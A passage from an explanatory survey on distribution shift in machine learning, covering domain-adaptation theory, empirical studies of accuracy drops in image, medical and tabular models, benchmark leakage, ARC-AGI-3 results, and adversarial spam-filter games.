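The operator must also know which kind of shift has occurred. Under label shift, an example's weight should be its label's frequency in use divided by that label's frequency in training, rather than the same ratio for its input. Garg and colleagues prove that the same data can imply different errors under label shift and covariate shift. Suppose a detector's only feature is whether a file is compressed, and it flags the compressed ones. Half of its training files are malicious, and 90% of the malicious files and 2% of the harmless ones are compressed.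 In use, the share of compressed files falls from 46% to 10.8%. If this is label shift, malware now makes up 10% of files and the detector's error is 2.8%. If it is covariate shift, 9.3% of the uncompressed files are still malicious, as in training, and the error is 8.5%. An operator could avoid choosing between the two by weighting inputs and labels together, but *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that calculating these weights requires labelled data from both distributions.

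Weighting can even turn a perfect rule into a useless one. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their labels are 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, and then 1 again. The best threshold rule labels inputs 1 up to 0.7 and 0 above that, so it mislabels only the last tenth of the line. Suppose that all deployment inputs lie in that last tenth. Weighting makes the learner concentrate on the training examples there, which all have label 1, so the learner chooses a rule that labels everything 1. This reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the deployment labels are also 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

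With the odd-and-even construction, deployment inputs in the last tenth can have label 0 without violating covariate shift, even though the training examples there have label 1. Within that range, let training inputs occur only at odd positions on a very fine scale and deployment inputs only at even ones. No input then occurs in both samples, so no input's label changes. The exact weights Q(x)/P(x) no longer exist, but a method that chooses weights to make the two samples look alike under the threshold rules would still run.

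This construction also proves the other impossibility theorem. A single threshold can do fairly well on both distributions whichever labels are right, and λ shrinks towards 0 as the ranges at the end of the line get narrower. But no learner can determine which labels are right, so covariate shift and a small λ are not enough if the inputs differ greatly. Similar inputs and a small λ are enough together, as the bound shows, but covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

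### Making the inputs look alike

Neural networks compute intermediate features from their inputs, and some methods train them to produce features with the same distribution under P and Q. The divergence between the features can then fall to zero, but λ may rise. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with training inputs between −1 and 0 and deployment inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere, so one simple rule is perfect on both sets. A feature that adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input makes the two distributions match exactly, with both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the inputs labeled 1 are now the upper half of the training set and the lower half of the deployment set. Any rule that is perfect on the training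 inputs is therefore wrong on every deployment input, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

Matching also causes problems when malware is more common in training than in use. A rule that relies on perfectly matched features flags the same share of files under P and Q. If half the training files are malicious but only one in a thousand is malicious in use, the rule's error rates under P and Q must add up to at least 49.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from such a bound that feature-matching methods are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

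### Rare attacks disappear in the average

All the bounds so far concern the error over all inputs, and attacks may be a tiny fraction of these. Return to the EMBER2024 detector on the office network where one file in a thousand is malicious. Suppose attackers replace all their malware with new programs that the detector misses, while the harmless files stay the same. The results per million files are as follows:

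| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 55 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Error rate | 1.00% | 1.10% |
| Detection rate | 94.5% | 0% |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. Here it is 0.001, because 99.9% of files are the same as before. The detector's mistakes are one such set, so its error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. The error rate stays within this limit even though the detector misses every new attack.

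If attacks make up a share π of all files before and after a change, a total variation distance of τ allows the share of attacks that are missed to rise by as much as τ/π. To guarantee that the detection rate falls by no more than 5 points when π is 0.001, the distance must be at most 0.00005, or one file in 20,000. Even a change of one file in a thousand is hard to measure with a divergence estimate, because for threshold rules the estimate's margin for sampling error stays above 0.001 until the operator has about 735 million files from each distribution.

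If an operator applies the domain-adaptation bound to attacks alone, and the new attacks look nothing like the old ones, half the divergence can be close to 1. The detector could then miss every new attack without violating the bound.

Another idea is to train for the worst distribution within a certain distance of P. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) reports that, for classification errors, this selects the same rule as ordinary training if the distance compares how likely each example is under the two distributions, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence does. This is because the rule with the lower worst-case error is always the rule with the lower training error. Under such a distance, any examples can become more common, so there is no indication of which ones to prepare for.

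### Is resemblance necessary?

None of these results proves that a detector must fail on unfamiliar inputs. A detector whose rule is correct everywhere will work however much the inputs change. Aaronson and colleagues consider the condition behind the domain-adaptation bound overly strong and almost never met in cases of practical interest. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in later pictures, the two distributions don't overlap and their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but few people would expect the network to fail.

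One theorem applies when the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of the n available features. If the features that either rule uses have the same joint distribution under P and Q, the learned rule has the same error under both, however the other features change. This is because the features used by the rules determine whether the rules disagree. The number of examples needed to find the right features grows only with k·log n.

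The condition has to include the features that the learned rule depends on. A network could have learned to answer "cat" for a cat with a red pixel or a dog with a yellow one, and "dog" otherwise. This rule makes no mistakes in training but is wrong about every picture with a yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues compare it to a riddle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Every emerald seen so far is green, but also "grue", which in their version means green until January 1, 2030 and blue after that. They prefer "green" because it depends on one fewer feature than "grue", which also depends on the date.

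An operator may be able to find out which features a detector uses and check whether their distribution has changed. But the true rule is unknown, so nobody can check every feature it depends on. If malicious code starts to appear in a part of the file that the detector's features don't describe, those features may look the same as before even though the correct labels have changed.

Even a preference for simple rules may not settle which rule to learn, because two equally simple rules can fit the same training data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example using a square divided into quarters. Training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and deployment inputs fill the other two. The rules "label 1 in the right half" and "label 1 in the lower half" give the same label to every training input but different labels to every deployment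 input. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in training and deployment, so a monitor that checks one feature at a time would find no change. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that this problem goes away for a finite set of candidate rules if every possible input has some chance of appearing in training. Otherwise, learning can fail even when infinitely many inputs could appear in training, if none of them are inputs on which the candidates differ.

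Stronger assumptions can make it possible to prove that extrapolation works. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives guarantees well outside the training region for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in a small region determine their values elsewhere. Ordinary smoothness is too weak for such guarantees. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes two infinitely smooth processes that a learner cannot distinguish using a single window of observations. Neither kind of smoothness is a natural assumption for malware labels, which jump between 0 and 1.

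A learned rule can therefore work on inputs that don't resemble its training data, but its accuracy score alone is no evidence that it will. Garg and colleagues prove that labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy under Q only if further assumptions determine the correct labels there. They still offer a practical way to estimate the error under Q. Their method uses labelled data from P to find a confidence level such that the share of examples below it equals the error rate. It then predicts that the error under Q will equal the share of deployment inputs below the same level. In their experiments on images and text, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but they stress that it must fail for some shifts.

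*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes a method that searches for a simple rival rule that agrees with the classifier on training data and disagrees with it on deployment inputs. The paper's explicit assumption is that, if no such rival exists, a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. This is sensible for many natural shifts, but in the odd-and-even example no threshold rule would count as a serious rival, so the method would predict a low error for a classifier that is almost always wrong.

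### Invariance and causes

A more specific assumption is that some relationships stay the same while others change. Arjovsky discusses a classifier that learns to recognise cows from pictures taken mostly on green pastures and then fails on cows at the beach. The background predicted the label well in training, but only the animal's shape predicts it everywhere.

He also gives a numerical version. X₁ is a random number, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is β times Y plus noise. X₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. If β is 10 in training, the best linear rule relies mainly on X₂ and has a mean squared error of about 0.01, compared with 1 for a rule that uses only X₁. If β later changes to −200, the first rule's error rises to about 865, while the second's stays at 1.

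Training data from a second environment, where β is 20, would reveal the problem, because the best way to predict Y from X₂ differs between the two environments but the best way to predict it from X₁ does not. Invariant risk minimization, the method in Arjovsky's thesis, looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every training environment. Mixing the examples would hide this difference, and splitting one dataset at random would not create it, because both halves would have the same distribution.

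Arjovsky proves that a rule has low error in every environment if the relationship it relies on holds in all of them, including future ones, and its training error is low for every value of the features it uses. If the relationship varies slightly between environments, the error increases only in proportion. He acknowledges that nobody can verify in advance that the relationship holds everywhere, because that includes environments nobody has seen. His results therefore rely on the training environments being varied enough. For linear rules, the number of environments required can grow with the number of features, though two are enough for some special families of problems.

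Causal structure is one reason to expect invariance. In the numerical example, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. Arjovsky shows that if environments can differ by any intervention that leaves the process producing Y intact, a rule is invariant exactly when it predicts Y from the direct causes of Y. In malware detection, what a program does to its victim may be a more stable sign of malware than how its author packaged it. But an attacker can also invent a new kind of harm, and past environments may contain no information about it.

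*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows which parts of such an assumption can be tested with data. The paper assumes that at least one of a known collection of feature maps, or ways of describing the inputs, is suitable for both distributions. A suitable map has three properties. It keeps the information needed to classify training inputs, which can be tested with labelled training data. It places every deployment input close to some training input, which can be tested with unlabelled deployment data. Deployment inputs also have the same correct label as the training inputs near them, which can be tested only with labelled deployment data. If some map in the collection passes the first two tests but lacks the third property, then for every learner, some labelling of the deployment inputs fits the training data and the assumption but makes the learner fail.

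A modest number of labelled deployment examples can be enough, because the learner needs them only to choose among the maps. If each map selects K of D features, the number of labels needed grows roughly with K·log D. But someone must first find and label these examples, and a new attack that the detector misses comes without a label.

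## What happens to trained models when conditions change without an attacker

The bounds on error under a changed distribution allow anything from no loss of accuracy to complete failure, so researchers have to run experiments to measure how much accuracy models lose in practice. They can measure it because they have the labels that an operator usually lacks. In the best-known of these experiments, the researchers tried to keep all conditions the same.

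### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of Flickr photographs sorted into a thousand categories. For most of a decade, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on the same ImageNet test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, showed them in grids of 48, and paid workers to pick out those that belonged to a given category. They then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies, the share of workers who picked each image, matched those of the original test images. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection.

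Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point in either direction. Years of reuse of the old test set doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because the newest models, which would have gained most from that reuse, tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 80% lost about 11 points and a model at 60% lost about 14.

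Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. Models scored 11.8 points below their original accuracy on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points below it at 0.85, and 2.1 points above it at 0.93. A smaller check with CIFAR-10 suggested that the new images were no harder for people. This is a covariate shift because the right label for each photograph stayed the same while photographs that models find difficult became more common.

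Part of the drop came from the matching. Each selection frequency was based on only about ten workers, so some candidate images looked clearer than they were by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained, give or take 1.5. The drop is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail on a faithful copy of their test set, but much better evidence that small differences in how people select images can change accuracy by ten points.

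### Ten datasets from practice

Organisations that put models to use often face larger changes. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which training and test data come from different places, times or groups of people. Standard training gave these results on five of them:

| Task | What changed | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
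| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat in photos | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Naming land use in satellite images, worst region | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing Python code | Software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The animal scores are F1 scores averaged over all species. Both missed and false identifications lower an F1 score. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

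The score "without the shift" is hard to choose. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than others, and dense wheat is difficult for any model, so a lower score on new fields could reflect denser wheat as well as the shift. For the wheat and satellite images, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a comparison model on data that included some from the new conditions, and tested both models under those conditions. For the tissue slides in the table, the comparison used new slides from the training hospitals, so some of that 23-point gap could come from the slides from elsewhere being harder.

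Koh and colleagues also tried training methods designed for such shifts. One of them, invariant risk minimization, scored 15.1 on the animal photographs, about half the score of standard training. On the tissue slides it scored 64.2, compared with 70.3 for standard training, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. The one clear success was on a program that recognises abusive comments. Standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average but only 56.0% for the demographic group with the worst results. A method that concentrates on the worst group during training raised that group's accuracy to 70.0%.

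### Driving scenes and household incomes

WILDS can't show how often a shift does damage, because it includes datasets with large performance drops and leaves out others where accuracy held up. One excluded dataset was BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes in which a model has to recognise objects. Moving to new driving locations did not appreciably reduce performance. This is mainly a covariate shift, because streets look different from place to place but the correct label for a bus stays the same. The average result is encouraging for object recognition, but an average can hide failures on rare objects, just as it can hide missed attacks.

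*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that in tables of facts about people, the relationship between features and label often changes because the tables leave out relevant facts. It examines 7,650 cases in which a model learns from people in one place and makes predictions about people in another, using three datasets, one of them on income. For example, two people of the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts because wages differ between their regions. If the table doesn't record local wages, using the model in a new region causes concept drift in the strict sense, which importance weighting for covariate shift can't correct.

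Lenders score credit applications from the same sort of table. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers have paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, even though such data is used in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The driving result is therefore a poor guide to how well a credit model would work in a new region.

### When accuracy under shift follows a line

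The regular pattern in the ImageNet experiment turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. With both scales stretched near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as logistic regression lay on the same line as neural networks. Longer training, or more data of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not off it.

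The domain-adaptation bound doesn't predict this, since it allows any pattern within its limit. Recht and colleagues suggest one way in which a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and suppose the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

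accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ stretches the accuracy scale and gives (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). This is a linear function of s on any test set, so the stretched accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. Suppose σ² is 1 on both sets and the mean difficulty rises by 0.5 from the first to the second. A model with 80% accuracy falls to about 69%, and one with 95% falls to about 90%. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes that the same images are hard for all models.

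That assumption fails if models rely on different cues, and in some such cases accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict accuracy on new data. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies between about 50%, the level of guessing, and 95% at a new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed tissue. Training on artificially altered copies of the slides narrowed this range considerably but did not eliminate it. A buyer comparing two models by their ordinary test scores could not tell which one would fail.

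Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced cases where better ordinary accuracy goes with worse accuracy under shift. They took satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, corrupted each label with probability one half, and trained more than 400 networks in different configurations. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, the two accuracies were inversely related. The accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, though less closely, when the networks did not fit all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

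To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, because the relevant ones indicate the correct label. It ends up with small weights on many irrelevant features. If a shift moves k of these features in a harmful direction, their combined effect grows in proportion to k, while independent random variation grows only with √k, so the variation can't cancel that effect when k is large. In simulations with linear classifiers, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. The drop occurred because, at a fixed rate of labelling mistakes, a larger dataset contains more mistakes to memorise.

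Operators without labels for the new data can try to estimate the drop in accuracy from the model's own behaviour. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* compares three such methods across many shifts. The methods are accurate on average, but they usually overstate accuracy, and they overstate it more when true accuracy is low, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

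### Pneumonia models in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the cause of one failure. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai images to detect pneumonia, and used the Indiana images only as an outside test.

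A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from NIH and Mount Sinai had a ROC AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It did better on the combined group because knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. About nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the images without it came from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

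Another network identified which hospital system had taken each X-ray, and was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To test whether this ability affected diagnosis, Zech and colleagues drew training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the diagnostic network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on new patients from the training hospitals but not on patients in Indiana.

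The images from Indiana looked different from those of the training hospitals, which is a change in p(x). Marks that identified Mount Sinai were good evidence of pneumonia in the pooled data, but no such mark had the same meaning in Indiana. Pneumonia was also much rarer there, at 1.0% of images, though this does not affect ROC AUC.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Some of the drop may also come from labelling, because people labelled the Indiana images from radiologists' reports, while programs labelled the others. Two other networks showed no statistically significant drop in Indiana. The network trained at NIH alone scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana. Each did clearly worse at the other's hospital.

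### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Models already in wide use have had similar trouble. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported a ROC AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, but outside evaluations gave a pooled 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual sites ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

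In this case, both the conditions and the definition of a correct answer changed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several possible causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor and the use of nonclinical labels for sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order may predict a recorded diagnosis well but give little early warning. How well it predicts also depends on each hospital's habits. If evaluators define sepsis by clinical signs instead of the nonclinical labels, p(y | x) changes even where the patients and their treatment stay the same.

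Epic released a second version in 2022, a set of decision trees that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Local training may explain much of the gain, but Epic had also changed the predictors and the type of model, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes. Even after local training, no single alarm level suited all four systems. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those levels had sepsis.

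A model's performance can also drop within the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that recognises COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It scored 0.76 on patients from the dataset used to train it, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that continued until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time can't be the only difference. Hospitals often have no such figures. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of 75 studies of models for sepsis patients, found that 27 tested their model on outside data and only three had prospective evidence, from patients followed forward in time.

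### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as the marks that identified Mount Sinai. Using a shortcut lowers a model's error on the training data and on any test set from the same source, so the model scores better on an ordinary test and the shortcut goes undetected.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation with two features, shape and colour. Shape determines the label in both training and later use. Colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% afterwards. Standard training produced a rule whose accuracy fell from near 99% on the training data to 14% after the change. A rule that used only shape stayed near 85% in both. Anyone choosing between the two rules by ordinary test scores would have picked the one that failed after the change.

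A model may rely on a misleading cue even when it doesn't need to. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied easy tasks in which a simple classifier should succeed without the cue, and found that models trained in the standard way still used it. They attribute this to the way the cue skews the geometry and statistics of the training data. Removing noise or making the genuine feature clearer may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

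*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes correlation shift, in which a shortcut stops working, from diversity shift, in which inputs come from a region that training never covered, such as photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. Collecting a wider range of inputs can help with diversity shift, but it doesn't fix a shortcut that holds across the whole collection.

### Very large models and new problems

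The models described so far learned one task from one collection of data. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, and many also learn from images and code. They solve problems that their makers never specifically trained them for. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a model's success still depends on new data resembling its training data.

Broad training may help a model handle changed conditions in two ways. It may simply make more inputs familiar, because a model trained on a little of everything rarely receives anything unlike its training data. Or it may teach the model procedures, such as forming a guess and checking it, that also work on unfamiliar material. If familiarity is the whole explanation, accuracy should fall steadily as similar material becomes rarer in the training data, but it should fall much less if procedures carry over. Researchers can test this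 by counting how often material like each test problem occurs in the training data. But they need access to that data, which companies seldom publish for their leading models, and a measure of similarity that captures more than shared words.

Indirect evidence suggests that broader training changes how models respond to some shifts and makes no visible difference to others. Miller and colleagues compared models trained only on the task's own data with models first trained on ImageNet. On the satellite images, both groups lay on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy after the shift, so broader training gave no protection beyond what ordinary accuracy implied. On the animal photographs, the ImageNet-trained models followed a different line.

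*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether a language model that does well under one shift also does well under others. One of its tasks is to judge how two sentences are logically related. Models with good ordinary accuracy tend to do well on all shifted test sets, so the paper first controls for ordinary accuracy, and finds no consistent pattern in what remains. For the same model, results on two shifted test sets may rise together while results on another two move in opposite directions, and the pairs that agree for one model may disagree for another. If a model had learned one sound procedure for the task, its results should rise and fall together more consistently. A good result on one shifted test set is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well on another.

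*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a 2025 study of vision-language models, provides some evidence that models can learn procedures that transfer to new conditions. The study gave Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 additional training on questions about images with misleading cues, then tested them on types of misleading cue left out of that training. The more types the training included, the better the models did on the new ones, so they had learned something more general than a list of cues to avoid. But their accuracy on questions without misleading cues fell. According to the paper, part of their earlier success may have come from shortcuts.

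### Games that no model has seen

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to test how well a system solves problems it could not have memorised. The first version, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to another grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reported a score of 97.5% for the language model Claude Opus 5. The survey also describes two networks far smaller than a large language model. One, with 7 million adjustable parameters, reached 45%, and the other, with 76,000, reached 20% to 34%. A system can therefore score fairly well on these puzzles without broad training, so a fairly good score alone is not evidence of what broad training contributes.

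The third version replaces puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives no instructions, so the player has to find out by experimenting what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. People can solve all the games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the games as "never-before-seen", and most are unpublished. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are reserved for the organisers' own tests, and 55 are for a competition.

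Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. An agent's credit on each level is (human actions / agent actions)², capped at 1.15, where the human is a first-time player. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An agent that completes every level with twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. One that matches the human on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

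At the release in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. By July, the Foundation had reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations and actions between a game and a model, and the Standard one is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than a person, or that it was more efficient but left some levels unfinished.

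These results rule out the simplest form of the familiarity explanation, that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. Astra had to work out the rules of unpublished games, so its score is unlikely to come from remembering particular games. Familiarity could still have helped, because the public games show what the hidden ones are like and a company can build thousands of similar games to train on. That practice would make the format and the usual kinds of rule familiar, even though each game is new. We can't tell from the published scores how much of the rise from 0.50% came from such practice and how much from better general reasoning. Either way, a forecast based on the March results would have been badly wrong by September.

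Unlike most of the shifts in this section, the games also give the agent a response to every action, which it can use to learn about the unfamiliar environment and correct wrong guesses. A model that labels a single X-ray gets no such response. The impossibility results for domain adaptation apply to learners that have no labels from the new distribution, and an agent that can experiment is in a better position. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a system can adapt to a new problem with feedback, but much weaker evidence that its first answer will be right.

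### Leaked test items

All such comparisons become harder to interpret if the training data contains test problems. Companies collect training text from public websites where benchmarks and their answers circulate. Even if the overlap is accidental, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the test score.

Suppose a model answers 60% of unfamiliar questions correctly, and 30% of a test's questions appeared in its training data, where it memorised the answers. It scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%. A second model that answers 68% of unfamiliar questions correctly and was trained on none of the test's questions scores 68%, so the weaker model gets the higher score. Exact copies of test questions are easy to search for in training data, but a translation or a paraphrase can leak an answer too.

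Leakage also distorts comparisons between common and rare problems. Famous problems often appear in training data with their solutions. If a model is more accurate on them, it may have learned the subject better from many examples, or it may have just remembered the answers. When a model solves a leaked problem that researchers believe is new, its success looks like proof that it learned a transferable procedure.

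Keeping test questions hidden reduces the risk of leakage, though testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its maker's servers. Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind, as Recht and colleagues did for the ImageNet image test, and see whether scores fall. A fall is evidence of leakage only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. In the ImageNet experiment, a slight difference in difficulty caused most of the drop.

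## How attackers choose the inputs a model will see

When conditions change without an attacker, as they did with the X-rays from hospitals in Indiana, inputs that the model gets wrong appear only as often as they happen to occur. A spammer, by contrast, looks for messages that the filter gets wrong and sends more of them. The deployment distribution Q then depends on the defender's rule f, so we can write it as Q(f), and it changes when the defender changes the rule.

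Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that methods for handling concept drift do not solve this problem, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. Cavallaro (2023), in the talk *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, describes the same pattern in malware detection. Attackers respond immediately to a new detector, and their response shifts the data.

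### A spam filter as a game

The defender first deploys a rule. The attacker has an input that the rule would flag, and looks for the easiest way to change it so that it passes and still serves its purpose. If getting through is worth the effort, the attacker sends the altered version.

Suppose a filter counts the links to shops and the work words, such as "meeting", in each message. Half of all messages are spam. Spam messages have no work words, and 70% of them have four links while 30% have two. Of the ordinary messages, 50% have no links and three work words, 40% have one link and two work words, and 10% are newsletters with three of each.

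Getting a message through is worth 5 cents to the spammer. Removing a link costs 2 cents in lost sales, adding a work word costs 0.1 cents, and adding a link is free. A message without links sells nothing, so the spammer never removes the last one. Here are three possible rules:

| Flag a message if it has | Error on old mail | Spam caught after the response | Ordinary mail blocked | Error after the response |
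|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two more links than work words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| More than one link | 5% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Any link | 25% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The first rule classifies old mail perfectly, but the spammer can beat it by adding at most three work words, which costs up to 0.3 cents. The spammer can get two-link spam past the second rule by dropping one link, but would have to drop three links from four-link spam, which costs 6 cents and isn't worth it. The third rule's error stays the same because the spammer has no useful response, but the rule blocks half of the ordinary mail.

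No other fixed rule beats the second. Any rule that passes the newsletters also passes all the spam, since the spammer can turn a four-link message into a copy of a newsletter for 2.3 cents. Any rule that passes ordinary one-link messages lets the spammer get two-link spam through for at most 2.2 cents. So the defender can only choose which ordinary mail to block. A defender who chose by test score would pick the first rule, which is the worst of the three.

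The best rule also depends on the costs. If getting through were worth 7 cents, four-link spam would pass the second rule too, that rule's error would rise to 55%, and the third rule would be best. With malware, practical limits restrict what attackers can change. Cavallaro explains that an altered program must still run and do its damage, look plausible, and survive any processing the defender applies before classifying it.

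### What happened with real email

Dalvi and colleagues tested this game on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, scores each word in a message by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, then adds up the scores. The spammer's best response is the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the filter's limit.

The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when nobody had tampered with them. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter was designed to anticipate these changes. For each incoming message, it calculated which spam messages the spammer could have turned into this one, and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam. Words that a spammer would add to make a message look innocent therefore made it more suspicious. This filter missed 93 messages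 and blocked no ordinary mail, whereas the first had blocked two ordinary messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 messages and the first missed 408.

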